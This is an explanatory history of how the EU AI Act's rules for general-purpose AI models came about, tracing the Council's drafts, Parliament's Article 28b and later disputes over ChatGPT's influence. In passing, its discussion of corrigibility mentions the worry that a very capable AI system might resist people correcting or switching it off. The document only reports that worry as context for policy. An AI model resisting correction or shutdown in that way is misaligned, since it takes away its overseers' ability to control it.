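# Expectations of AI progress behind the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI

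## What the rules require and how they were made

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It has been in force since 1 August 2024 and binds anyone who puts AI on the EU market, wherever they are based. Most of its articles concern particular uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the large, versatile models on which companies build products like ChatGPT. Everyone who brings a GPAI model to the EU market has certain duties. The makers of the most capable ones have further duties because lawmakers judged that such models could pose "systemic risk", meaning harm that can spread at scale across the Union.

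The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the Act in April 2021 without any rules for general-purpose models, and legislators added them over the next three years. One explanation is that lawmakers expected AI to transform the economy within a few years and prepared for it. Another is that ChatGPT became famous in the winter of 2022–23 and politicians wanted the law to cover it. Much of the evidence for either explanation is in the details of the text and the order in which they were added.

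### A law about uses

Margrethe Vestager, then an executive vice-president of the Commission, presented the proposal to the press on 21 April 2021. She said the framework "doesn't look at AI technology itself" but at how people use it and what for (*Speech by Executive Vice-President Vestager at the press conference*). In the *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021), which accompanied the draft, the Commission also tied the risks to certain uses of the technology.

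The scheme sorts AI uses into four levels of risk. Most AI falls in the lowest level, minimal risk, where the Act adds no duties; spam filters are the usual example. The second level covers limited-risk uses, such as a chatbot that helps customers book tickets, whose makers must let people know they are dealing with a machine. The proposal dealt mainly with the third level, high-risk uses such as sorting CVs, deciding who gets a mortgage and steering a car. The highest level covers practices that the Commission wanted to ban, including social scoring and toys that persuade children to do something dangerous.

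Nearly all the requirements apply to high-risk systems. Their providers must use good data, document how the system works, inform its users, arrange for human oversight and meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity. They must also put the system through a conformity assessment and attach the CE mark, the logo that certifies many kinds of goods in Europe (Liboreiro, 2021, *'The higher the risk, the stricter the rule'*). This approach applies product-safety law to software. When the European Commission drafted the proposal, it estimated that 85% of AI systems would face no requirements.

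The pyramid classifies a system by its purpose, though, and a general-purpose model has no single purpose. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) points out that such a model therefore cannot be assigned to a risk category. If a recruitment firm, a bank and a games studio all build on the same model, the recruiter's and the bank's products are high-risk and the game is not, but the model itself could belong to any level or none. If the law treated the model as high-risk because somebody might use it for hiring, its maker would have to meet the full high-risk requirements for every harmless use as well. If the law ignored the model, the recruiter would have to vouch for training data it had never seen and tests it had not run. And by Vestager's own example, a general chatbot would be a limited-risk product, whose maker would have to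 do little more than tell the public that it was a chatbot.

### The two tiers

The legislators responded by putting duties on the model itself. The Act distinguishes a model from a system, which is a model plus whatever else makes it usable, such as an interface. *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, the European Commission's set of questions and answers, explains that the rules for systems depend on the context of use, while the rules for general-purpose models apply whatever the use. This clearly departs from the 2021 principle. Yet *Recital 26* of the final Act still describes the risk-based approach as banning some practices, setting requirements for high-risk systems and requiring transparency for others, and does not mention models.

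The Act defines a GPAI model as one that shows significant generality, can competently do a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as GPAI if its training took more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider only in exceptional cases, when the adaptation uses more than a third of the computing used for the original.

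*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, sets out four duties for all providers:

- They must keep technical documentation of the model, including how they trained and tested it and what the evaluations found, and hand it over on request to the AI Office (the Commission body that supervises these models) or to national authorities.
- They must give the firms that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do, and to meet their own obligations under the Act.
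- They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes finding and respecting the notices by which rights holders reserve their works.
- They must publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the content they used for training.

Providers from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. The second duty fixes the problem with the pyramid by giving the recruiter in the example above the facts it needs to answer for a high-risk product. None of the four duties depends on a forecast, since all of them would make sense even for a model that never improved.

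Open models get a partial exemption. A provider that releases a model under a free and open-source licence and publishes its weights (the learned numbers that make up the model), its architecture and information on its use is exempt from the first two duties and from appointing a representative. The European Commission's reason is that such models are already transparent because they are open. It reads the condition narrowly and excludes developers who charge for the model. The copyright policy and the training summary remain compulsory for everyone.

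The stricter tier covers GPAI models with systemic risk. The Act defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models at the time. The risk must also have a significant effect on the EU market, either because the model reaches so many people or because it could do foreseeable damage to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition therefore refers to both what the technology can do and how widely it is used.

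The law presumes that a model belongs in the tier if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The provider must then notify the Commission within two weeks, and may argue that the model is less capable than would be expected from that much computation. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent, based on criteria that include the number of users and the model's access to tools.

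*Article 55*, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives providers in this tier four duties beyond those in Article 53. They must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, which means trying to make the model misbehave. They must assess and reduce systemic risks, including those that arise during development. They must track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the hardware it runs on against attack. *Recital 114*, in the European Commission's edition, adds that evaluations should take place particularly before the model first goes on the market, that outside testers may do them, and that risk management should continue throughout the model's life.

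Open models are not exempt here. The Commission's reason, given in its questions and answers, is that once the weights are public, other people can more easily remove any protections the developer built in, so the developer may need to deal with the risks before release.

The rules are more specific about aims than about methods. In *General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence (GPAI) Models and GPAI Models with Systemic Risk*, a study for the research organisation RAND, Smith, Stanley and colleagues (2024) noted that the Act does not fully specify which tests a provider has to run. Legislators left that to codes of practice, which providers can follow to show that they comply. A provider that uses another method has to convince the Commission that it is adequate. Breaking the rules can cost a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

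### How the EU made the law

Three institutions had a hand in the text. Under what the EU calls the ordinary legislative procedure, the Commission drafts a proposal and sends it to the European Parliament, whose members represent citizens, and to the Council, where the governments of the member states sit. Each works out its own version. Neither can overrule the other, and there is no law until both have agreed on an identical text, as Del Monte (2025) sets out in *Understanding trilogue*. To get there faster, negotiators from the two bodies meet informally, with the Commission present, in sessions known as trilogues. The Council's opening position for these talks is its "general approach". The European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*, a running file on the law, and the database European Sources Online supply most of the dates:

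| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 April 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act, with no rules for general-purpose models |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | The Council adopts its general approach, with new provisions on AI that can serve many purposes |
| 14 June 2023 | Parliament adopts its position, with layered rules that reach foundation models, its term for roughly what became GPAI models |
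| June–December 2023 | Trilogues |
| 9 December 2023 | Negotiators reach a provisional agreement, with separate rules for models that could pose systemic risk |
| 13 March 2024 | Parliament approves the Act by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions |
| 21 May 2024 | The Council approves it |
| 12 July 2024 | The Act appears in the EU's Official Journal |
| 1 August 2024 | The Act enters into force; its duties start to apply in stages |

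### What a lawmaker might have believed

Someone could have voted for these rules on any of several views about AI, and four are worth keeping apart.

The most modest reason for the rules was that a popular product needed them. A lawmaker could believe this without having any opinion about the future. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, companies were building on models like it, and the draft Act did not properly cover such models. This reason is enough to account for most of Article 53.

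A lawmaker might also have believed that models would keep improving fast. This belief concerns the pace of improvement and implies little about where it leads. It would naturally make a lawmaker cautious about writing today's facts into a statute that will still be in force in ten years.

Another expectation is that models might soon gain specific dangerous abilities, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon. A model could do that and still be bad at most jobs. A legislator with this worry would likely require adversarial testing before release and strong security around the weights, although companies can also use that kind of testing to look for racial bias.

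The last and largest belief is that AI was only a few years from matching human reasoning (human-level AI) or changing society on the scale of the industrial revolution (transformative AI). In Paris in February 2025, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*).

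Anyone who holds the last belief more or less has to expect fast progress too, but someone can expect models to improve quickly, and worry about weapons, while thinking that economies change slowly. Hundreds of parliamentarians and 27 governments had to accept the same text, and they could do so for different reasons, so the EU doesn't hold any of these views the way one person would.

### What can count as evidence

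Four kinds of evidence bear on which beliefs were at work, and each has a weakness.

Drafting dates are the hardest evidence to dispute. A provision that was in a draft before ChatGPT launched on 30 November 2022 cannot be a response to it. The Council adopted its position six days after the launch but had drafted it over many months, so it is unlikely to be a reaction. A later date proves much less, because a rule written after the launch could be a response to politicians' constituents using ChatGPT or to what it showed the technology could now do. Gstrein and colleagues write that ChatGPT's popularity surprised EU legislators, and also that the Act marks a shift from reactive to proactive governance. Both can be true, but they find the shift most visible in the Act's 68 legal definitions, which are better evidence of ambitious drafting than of any expectation about AI.

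The harms a provision addresses are a clue to what its drafters feared. A copyright rule suggests concern about products already on sale. One of the Act's recitals (the explanatory paragraphs at its head) mentions chemical and biological weapons and loss of control over autonomous models, which suggests concern about what models might be able to do. But a list of harms doesn't show when the drafters expected them or how likely they thought they were. A recital also imposes no duty, so it is an easy place to include a worry that only a few negotiators shared.

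The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold through a delegated act, a kind of secondary legislation that avoids reopening the whole law. Legislators evidently expected the number to go out of date. But they gave the Commission a similar power over the list of high-risk uses, so the power to change the threshold partly reflects how the EU writes technical law. The definition of high-impact capabilities is stronger evidence that they expected progress, because it compares each model with the most advanced models of its day and the standard therefore rises as those models improve, but it doesn't show how much progress they expected.

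Policymakers' own statements are the most direct evidence of what they expected, but also the easiest to read too much into. Politicians speak to investors and voters as well as for the historical record, and after a law has passed they have reasons to describe it as far-sighted. They can also emphasise developments that their draft rules don't address. At the proposal's launch in April 2021, Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said that AI had "reached new capacities fuelled by computing power", as Liboreiro reported, but the proposal contained no rule based on computing power.

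## General-purpose AI in the Council's drafts before ChatGPT, 2021–2022

When OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the EU's governments had already spent a year drafting rules for general-purpose AI. Their first draft exempted the makers of such systems from the Act's requirements. Their last draft applied high-risk requirements to the makers but left the details for later. The reasons are set out fairly openly in the drafts and accompanying notes.

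### What the 2021 proposal asked of model makers

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 mentioned the companies that supply models only in a recital. Under it, suppliers of software tools, pre-trained models and data "should cooperate, as appropriate" with the firms that build AI systems and with the authorities. Kutterer explains in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, written soon after the December 2023 agreement, that the Commission assumed anyone building a high-risk product would obtain the necessary information from its suppliers, and that it mostly had narrow models in mind, each trained for a single task such as classifying images. A firm that buys such a model can ask its supplier precise questions because both know what the model is for.

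In August 2021 several respondents to the public consultation told the Commission that this picture was going out of date. Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues (2021), writing on behalf of researchers in Cambridge and Valencia in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation*, pointed to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, and MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned to play games. They expected other firms to adapt such systems for sensitive purposes, such as legal or medical decisions. The proposal did not make clear whether the original developer or the adapting firm would then have to meet the high-risk requirements, and they thought this could create loopholes. They urged the Commission to act "before these systems become more dominant in the market".

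The researchers also argued that AI was progressing so rapidly that its effects were difficult to anticipate, so the Commission should be able to add whole new areas to the high-risk list, not just new uses within the eight existing areas. They suggested that the EU's public register of AI systems might one day need to record the computing resources used to train a system. They made this suggestion more than two years before negotiators agreed on the threshold of 10^25 operations, but they proposed only a database entry, not a legal trigger.

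The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published its response, *FLI Position Paper on the EU AI Act* (2021), on 4 August. According to a literature note on the paper, its first recommendation was to take account of the full risks of AI, including future ones. Its example was a present harm, GPT-3's tendency to write sentences linking Muslims with violence. In *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, Uuk (2026) recalls that the institute and others warned that the proposal "had no answer to general-purpose AI". This is somewhat stronger than the complaint by Clarke and colleagues that the answer was unclear. Uuk works for the institute and helped to shape the later provisions, so the article is partly a participant's defence of the result. However, the Cambridge submission confirms that the warnings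 came in August 2021.

### Slovenia's exemption

The Council's presidency, which rotates among member state governments every six months, drafts the compromises. Slovenia held it in the second half of 2021. Eighteen member states sent written comments on the first part of the proposal, and on 22 November the presidency reported on progress in a paper that shares the law's name, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). The paper explains that the presidency wanted to add a title on general-purpose AI because such technology can end up inside another company's system, and its original provider may have little or no influence over whether that system complies with the law.

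The draft followed a week later, in a Council of the EU paper of 29 November 2021 with the same name. Under its new Article 52a, selling or using a general-purpose system did not by itself bring that system under the Act. Anyone who marketed or used the system for a regulated purpose counted as its provider, with all of a provider's duties. So did anyone who built it into a regulated product, even without modifying it. The same rule applied to open-source systems. The legal reasoning in the accompanying recital was that a general-purpose system has no "intended purpose". The makers of general-purpose systems were again only supposed to cooperate. A recruitment firm that built on GPT-3 would therefore have been responsible for the whole product.

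Later accounts of this draft conflict. Uuk calls it the "earliest hint" of a gap in the Act's structure and credits the presidency with suggesting that general-purpose AI might need its own treatment. Kutterer writes that the presidency explicitly excluded such systems. Kutterer is right about the legal effect. In its summary of the changes, the presidency wrote that placing a general-purpose system on the market or using it "should not trigger any of the requirements" of the Act. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act* described the change at the time as an exclusion, and so did Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), with the caveat that high-risk applications remained covered. For example, a developer that sold its own model specifically for sorting CVs would still have become the provider of a high-risk system.

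Uuk still has a point, because Slovenia's draft was the first from the Council to give general-purpose AI its own description and title. The progress report also listed the division of responsibilities as unresolved, since several governments had noted that providers would carry most of the burden and that the boundaries between companies were often blurred. *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, published on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that Slovenia's change weakened the Act but also made it possible to write rules for general-purpose systems alone. Slovenia had created the category to exempt these systems, but the next two presidencies used it to impose duties.

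### France's separate title

The exemption favoured model makers at the expense of the firms that built on their models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), ALLAI, a Dutch organisation that promotes responsible AI, warned that the exemption could stifle innovation. The institute wanted the Act to cover general-purpose systems by default. In a passage reproduced in Open Future's *Future of Life Institute's paper on GPAI* (2022), it argued that software can move into new areas much faster than the EU can pass laws, and that EU companies should not carry all the responsibility for safety while the systems' creators carried none. The first argument rests on an expectation about how quickly people would adopt these systems, not how much more capable the systems would become.

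France, which took over the presidency in January 2022, reversed the Slovenian rule in a note to delegations dated 13 May, the Council of the EU's *Proposition de Règlement du Parlement européen et du Conseil* (2022). The note deleted Article 52a and added a new Title IA. Under it, any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system, or as a component of one, would have to meet the high-risk requirements on risk management, data quality, technical documentation, information for users, and accuracy and security. France left out automatic logging and human oversight, presumably because these depend on how somebody sets up the final product. The maker would also have to carry out its own conformity assessment, keep the documentation available for ten years, and give downstream firms the information they needed to comply, subject to protection for trade secrets. This last duty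 closely resembles the one in Article 53 of the final Act.

Because general-purpose systems lack a specific intended purpose, France's Article 4b interpreted references to "intended purpose" in the high-risk requirements as references to a system's possible use in a high-risk setting. ALLAI had proposed a related approach, common in EU product-safety law, in which a provider should try to foresee how people will reasonably use its system and classify it accordingly (ALLAI, 2023). Muller, in a statement to the German Bundestag, recognised the same idea in the Council's final text.

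Since almost any language model *may* be used to screen job applicants, Article 4b on its own would have covered nearly all of them. France added exemptions for small and medium-sized enterprises and for any provider that explicitly ruled out high-risk uses in its instructions. The provider had to do this in good faith, and the exclusion did not count if the provider had sufficient reason to think that people might misuse the system.

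The French presidency said its aim was to share responsibilities fairly along the AI value chain, the companies between the developer of a model and the people who use the final product. Slovenia had considered the same chain and concluded that the developer could not control what happened further down. France evidently thought the developer could still take on a good part of the responsibility.

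### The Czech general approach

The Czech presidency held a policy debate on 5 July 2022 and then put successive compromise texts to the other governments. On 18 November, Coreper, the committee of the member states' ambassadors to the EU, agreed unanimously to send the last of these to ministers without changes. The Council of the EU's paper of 25 November 2022 records the decision and contains the full text. Ministers adopted the text as the general approach on 6 December. The governments had settled the wording twelve days before ChatGPT came out, so the launch cannot have shaped it.

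The Czech text kept France's Title IA and the link to high-risk uses. The Act's detailed requirements were those for high-risk systems, so the Council extended them to a new group of companies instead of writing others. But they were hard to apply to general-purpose models. For example, training data had to have suitable statistical properties with regard to the people on whom the system was to be used, and the maker of a general-purpose model does not know who those people will be.

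The Council postponed the question. France had named the articles that applied. The Czech text instead referred to all the high-risk requirements and left the Commission to specify and adapt them in an implementing act within 18 months of the law's entry into force. An implementing act is secondary legislation that fills in the details of a law, and a committee of national representatives would have had to examine the Commission's draft of this one. Makers of general-purpose AI would have had none of these duties until the implementing act applied.

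The presidency gave practical reasons for the delay. The Commission would first consult and carry out a detailed impact assessment, and would take account of technical feasibility and of "market and technological developments". The presidency also wrote that the governments would "keep the final say" on how the requirements applied. Kutterer adds a political reason, that the delay avoided a clash between governments with diverging views. The public record only weakly supports this. Germany backed the text but, in a statement for the Council's minutes, asked for unspecified improvements. Bitkom (2022), the German digital industry association, objected that legislators were leaving a central question to the EU's administration even though the answer could be costly for companies.

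The Council also kept the exemption for providers that ruled out high-risk uses, without explaining why in the recitals. The most likely reason is that the Act defines a system's intended purpose as whatever its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. The provider's own statements therefore already did much to determine the risk level, and letting a model maker write "not for recruitment or credit scoring" follows the same logic. The Czech text did narrow the exemption somewhat. A provider now had to exclude *all* high-risk uses, where France had written "any", and it had to act once it learned of misuse, without waiting for the statistically significant trends mentioned in the French draft. Kutterer nonetheless concludes that model providers could have avoided regulation through their use policies. They would have lost business by doing so, since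 customers in hiring, banking and other high-risk fields could no longer have used the model within its terms.

### Fair shares or growing capability

The evidence in these drafts mostly suggests that the motive was to divide responsibility. The governments said so in each recital, and the details are consistent with it. Title IA covered any system that somebody might put to a regulated use, regardless of how capable it was. The definition, nearly identical in the French and Czech texts, covered systems meant for "generally applicable functions" such as speech recognition, pattern detection and translation. Mozilla (2022), the organisation behind the Firefox browser, observed that the debate tended to focus on frontier models, such as GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the image generator DALL·E 2, but that the proposed definitions would also cover the object-detection models that cloud companies were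 already selling widely. Mozilla worried that smaller firms adapting such systems would bear the costs. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute open letter for the inclusion of GPAI* (2022) records that ten civil society groups made a similar argument in October 2022, saying that developers and deployers should share the duties according to each company's control, resources and capabilities.

Providers could avoid the obligations by ruling out uses such as recruitment and credit scoring in their terms of use. This is hard to reconcile with a fear of what models might become able to do, because such a clause would not have reassured a government that expected general-purpose models to help amateurs make weapons. France's exemption for small companies is also hard to reconcile with that fear. It would have spared them paperwork, but a small company could also build a dangerous model.

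The Czech recital on general-purpose AI justified the implementing act partly by "fast evolving market and technological developments in the field", a phrase absent from the French recital. So by the autumn of 2022 the governments did expect the technology to keep changing, and they did not want to fix detailed requirements in the law. But the wording looks fairly routine, because the same text also gave the Commission implementing powers over the definition of machine learning, to take account of "market and technological developments". The phrase also does not specify how fast models would improve or what they would be able to do.

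A recital records a reason that all 27 governments could accept, so individual ministries may have expected more progress than the text shows. In 2021, the people who wrote that they expected rapid progress were researchers and campaigners outside the Council. The Council's drafts took up their question about who must comply, but included no test of a model's capabilities and no separate treatment for the most advanced models.

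## Parliament's rules for foundation models after ChatGPT, 2023

By the end of November 2022, the governments in the Council had agreed on a text, but the European Parliament was still working on its own. According to a May 2023 Associated Press report, its members had considered regulating general-purpose AI but were unsure how to go about it or whether it was necessary.

The launch of ChatGPT did not change this at once. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, led Parliament's work on the Act with the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei. In February 2023, when ChatGPT was already famous, Tudorache told Reuters that generative AI (AI that produces text, images and other content) was "not going to be covered" in depth. He also put data security ahead of warnings about human-like intelligence, saying "I am more afraid of Big Brother than I am of the Terminator." Coulter and Mukherjee quote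 both remarks in *Behind EU lawmakers' challenge to rein in ChatGPT and generative AI*.

Members began to reconsider soon afterwards. On 7 March, *ChatGPT broke the EU plan to regulate AI* (Volpicelli, 2023) reported that the chatbot was sending European rule-makers "back to the drawing board". Two German members had argued for reining in the technology by giving speeches in Parliament that ChatGPT had drafted. Later that month OpenAI released a stronger model, GPT-4, and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking developers to pause work on anything more powerful. Volpicelli's article predates both, so neither can have started the rethink, though either could have made it more urgent.

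On 17 April, the twelve members handling the Act published their own letter, promising rules for foundation models. That same day, Tudorache and Benifei proposed requiring companies with generative systems to disclose the copyrighted material they had trained on, according to four people at the meetings who spoke anonymously to Coulter and Mukherjee. Axel Voss, a German conservative, wanted companies to get permission from rights holders first, but the others thought this too restrictive. The members reached a deal 11 days after they started. Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* reported that the committee vote, planned for 26 April, had slipped to 11 May because of ChatGPT and similar systems.

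### The letter of 17 April

The letter is called *A call to action on very powerful AI from the European Parliament*, but it committed only its signatories. They were the two rapporteurs (the members who lead Parliament's work on a law), eight shadow rapporteurs (who follow the work for their political groups), and two members who had prepared opinions for other committees. Their groups ranged from the Greens to the right-wing European Conservatives and Reformists. Because the signatories were also drafting Parliament's text, the letter is unusually good evidence of what the drafters were willing to say together.

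Some of its claims described developments already visible in April 2023. The signatories wrote that recent advances had shown progress to be "faster and more unpredictable than policy-makers around the world have anticipated". They gave two reasons for stopping to reconsider their work: "widespread public access to powerful AI" and "exponential performance improvements over the last year" in AI that generates complex content. The second was a stronger claim about pace than the Council's routine phrase about fast-evolving technology. They concluded that, since the Act covered specific high-risk uses, it also needed "preliminary rules" for powerful general-purpose systems that people could easily adapt to many purposes.

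The signatories also warned that if politicians did nothing, AI might outrun people's "ability to steer it", which could lead to "more challenging future scenarios". They asked Ursula von der Leyen and Joe Biden, then the US president, to convene a summit to agree on principles for the "development, control, and deployment" of very powerful AI, and wanted EU and US officials in their joint Trade and Technology Council to prepare the agenda. They called on other countries, including non-democratic ones, to show restraint in pursuing such AI, and asked AI laboratories to "maintain control over the evolution" of what they were building.

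When describing what had already happened, the signatories mostly wrote of "powerful" AI, but in the title and their demands they wrote of "very powerful" AI, without defining it. They said they were determined to write rules "specifically tailored to foundation models", a kind of model already in wide use, with the goal of steering the development of very powerful AI. So they seem to have thought of the models of 2023 as an early stage of something, but they did not say what it was or when it would arrive. They also did not compare AI with human abilities or describe a specific catastrophe.

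The pause letter had been much more definite. It asked for a six-month halt to the development of systems more powerful than OpenAI's latest, and more than a thousand people from the technology world signed it, including Elon Musk. According to a Reuters article carried by The Jerusalem Post, it warned of misinformation on an unprecedented scale and of machines that might "outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace" humans. The MEPs wrote that they shared some of these concerns but disagreed with some of the "more alarmist statements". They also said they agreed with the letter's "core message", which they took to be that powerful AI needed "significant political attention". Most readers would have said that its core message was to halt development, but the MEPs took the part that supported their own work as legislators and left out the moratorium.

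Max Tegmark, the institute's president, told Reuters that the lawmakers were free to think what they liked "as long as they do the right thing", and that a key aim of the pause letter had been to bring talk of AI regulation into the mainstream. The letter achieved that in Brussels, where the legislators responsible for the Act cited it as a reason to go further less than a month after it was published. Its effect on the rules themselves is harder to find. The MEPs' two lead negotiators were proposing a rule about copyright on the same day that the MEPs called for a summit on the control of very powerful AI.

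### Article 28b

The European Parliament adopted its position on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, and set out the rules for foundation models in a new Article 28b. It defined a foundation model as one trained "on broad data at scale", designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of distinct tasks. A provider would have had to comply before putting the model on the market, whether it sold the model alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or released it as open source.

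| Duty in Article 28b | Harm or problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| **All foundation models** | |
| Identify and reduce foreseeable risks before and during development, for instance with independent experts, and document the risks that remain | Harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law |
| Use only datasets under suitable data governance, and check them for bias | Discrimination and poor data |
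| Design and test for appropriate performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility, safety and cybersecurity | Errors, opaque behaviour and attacks |
| Follow standards for saving energy and resources, and make consumption measurable | Environmental damage |
| Write technical documentation and clear instructions, and keep the documentation for ten years | Firms further down the chain cannot meet their own duties |
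| Run a quality management system | Careless compliance |
| Register the model in an EU database | Authorities and the public do not know which models exist |
| **Generative models, in addition** | |
| Make clear to people that AI is involved | Deception |
| Build in safeguards against output that breaks EU law | Illegal content |
| Publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the copyrighted training data | Use of protected works without the owners' knowledge |

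Only some of the harms in the right-hand column are named in the article; the others are inferred from the provider's obligations.

Most of the list would make sense even if models never improved. People were already complaining about bias, energy use, illegal content and copyright in existing models, and copyright owners were already suing companies over image generators. The extra duties in particular closely match the products of the time. When the committees voted in May, the European Parliament's press release, *AI Act*, gave GPT, the family of models behind ChatGPT, as its example of a generative foundation model.

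"Corrigibility" fits the pattern least well. In AI safety research, a corrigible system lets people correct it or switch it off, and researchers worry about this mainly because a very capable system might resist. But Article 28b does not define the word, and a provider could reasonably have read it as a requirement that faults be fixable. It is one of six qualities listed, and providers needed only "appropriate levels" of each.

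In the accompanying recitals, Parliament called for a "fair sharing of responsibilities" along the value chain, a reason also found in the Council's drafts. But Parliament also cited "significant uncertainty as to the way foundation models will evolve", along with the models' complexity and "unexpected impact". It left out simpler models made for a limited set of tasks because these were easier to interpret and so "less unpredictable", whereas the Council had put speech recognition and translation in the same category as GPT-3. Parliament singled out foundation models partly because of how the models behaved, which is closer to a worry about the technology than anything in the Council's text.

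The uncertainty also affected how Parliament wanted providers to show compliance. Parliament acknowledged in the recitals that expertise in certifying foundation models was lacking and that methods for outside audits were still developing. It therefore relied on techniques the industry was already using, such as model evaluation and red-teaming (a form of adversarial testing), and required providers to keep up with the "generally acknowledged state of the art". The standard for compliance would thus rise as testing improved, without a new law. The Commission and a new AI Office would review the rules for foundation models periodically because the field was "new and fast-evolving". Parliament wanted this AI Office to be an independent EU body run by a management board of national authorities, unlike the Commission department that later took the name.

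Parliament's rules were stricter than the Council's general approach in some respects and lighter in others. The duties applied directly, without an implementing act, and a provider could not avoid them by excluding high-risk uses in its terms. Article 28b also had no exemption for small companies. But Parliament stated that it was not treating foundation models as high-risk. Svenja Hahn, a German liberal who had signed the April letter, told Coulter and Mukherjee that people inside and outside Parliament had called for ChatGPT to be banned or classified as high-risk. She thought the compromise was "innovation-friendly" because it did neither.

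Parliament's rules gave a start-up with a modest open-source model the same basic duties as OpenAI with GPT-4. Additional duties depended on whether a model was used to generate content, whatever its abilities, so there was no tier for the most capable models. Uuk calls Parliament's rules a "dedicated tiered regime", which is true only in that generative models had more duties than other foundation models.

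Parliament's text did, however, address the largest models. It defined "large training runs" as the production of a powerful AI model that needs "computing resources above a very high threshold", but gave no number for the threshold. The AI Office would issue and update guidelines on where it lay, keep a record of known large training runs, and report every year on the development and spread of foundation models, with "policy options" for dealing with their risks and opportunities. It would also advise on trends, including "emerging systemic threats" from AI.

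Companies had no extra duties for large training runs, but Parliament assigned an office to monitor such runs. This went a little further than the Cambridge and Valencia researchers, who in 2021 had suggested only a database entry. Members evidently believed that the amount of computation indicated something important about a model and that the biggest models might eventually need separate rules, but in June 2023 they preferred to collect information first. The monitoring provision is the clearest trace in the adopted text of the letter's concern with very powerful AI.

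### Time pressure, alarm or an old gap

Tudorache explained the change to AP in May 2023, saying that lawmakers had not been sure general-purpose systems needed rules. "Then ChatGPT kind of boom, exploded", and any remaining doubt quickly vanished. Tudorache told Coulter and Mukherjee that it was surprising how easily members had agreed, and spoke of a shared understanding of how to regulate "at this point in time". In these remarks Tudorache discussed a product and the politics around it, and made no prediction about what AI will be able to do.

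AP also asked about the warnings from Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Tudorache said the warnings showed that the EU had made "the right call" in starting to draft rules in 2021. That gives the 2021 proposal more credit than it deserves, since it did not address the kind of system these critics were worried about.

Gabriele Mazzini, who led the drafting of that proposal at the Commission, gave a harsher account in an interview with the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* on 12 September 2025, which Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* quotes and summarises. He blamed the "enormous time pressure" that followed ChatGPT and the "apocalyptic scenarios" then in circulation. His examples included the pause letter and von der Leyen's warning about human extinction, though her warning came in September 2023, too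 late to have influenced Parliament's vote in June. In his account, lawmakers added a section on general-purpose models to a nearly finished law without adapting the risk categories to it. The terms of the Parliament and the Commission were due to end in 2024, and everyone wanted to be able to tell voters "We are regulating this for you".

TVBS News' *AI rules too ambiguous, says architect of EU's AI Act* quotes Mazzini making the point about ChatGPT even more strongly: "Without ChatGPT, the chapter on general-purpose AI models (GPAI) would never have existed." Taken literally, the claim is hard to reconcile with the Council's drafts, which had a separate title on general-purpose AI in May 2022. It is more plausible if it refers to the chapter's final form, because the Council's title covered systems and left the details for later. Nobody can know whether negotiators would have turned that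 title into rules for models without ChatGPT, but Tudorache's remarks of February 2023 suggest that Parliament, at least, would not have pushed for them.

Uuk agrees with Mazzini about ChatGPT's political effect but not about what it showed. Uuk says the gap in the law had been known since August 2021 and ChatGPT made it "politically impossible to ignore". On this view, legislators made the resulting additions to adapt to a technological shift while they still could. Uuk was answering critics of the EU in general and does not mention Mazzini by name.

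Mazzini and Uuk both have something at stake. Mazzini was defending an original design, built around uses, that others changed, and left the Commission in July 2024 disappointed with the result. *Gabriele Mazzini*, a short profile by the consultancy EY, describes a sought-after speaker and adviser on AI regulation. By September 2025 Mazzini doubted whether AI should be regulated as a technology at all. Uuk is head of European policy and research at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter in 2023 and helped shape the final rules. If panic produced those rules, the institute contributed to it. Uuk's article, published less than two weeks before the Commission's enforcement powers began in August 2026, covers the 2021 warnings but leaves out the pause letter.

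Mazzini's tone has also become more critical over time. In interviews in June and July 2024, around the time of leaving the Commission, Mazzini told Samila (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in Europe*, only that Parliament and the Council had felt the "new phenomenon had to be addressed". Mazzini later complained to Spence, in *The inside story of the EU's AI Act*, that some policymakers had "focused disproportionately on extreme, hypothetical risks". The later account may be franker, since a former official can speak more freely. It may also reflect hindsight, because by then the Act was unpopular with many businesses and governments.

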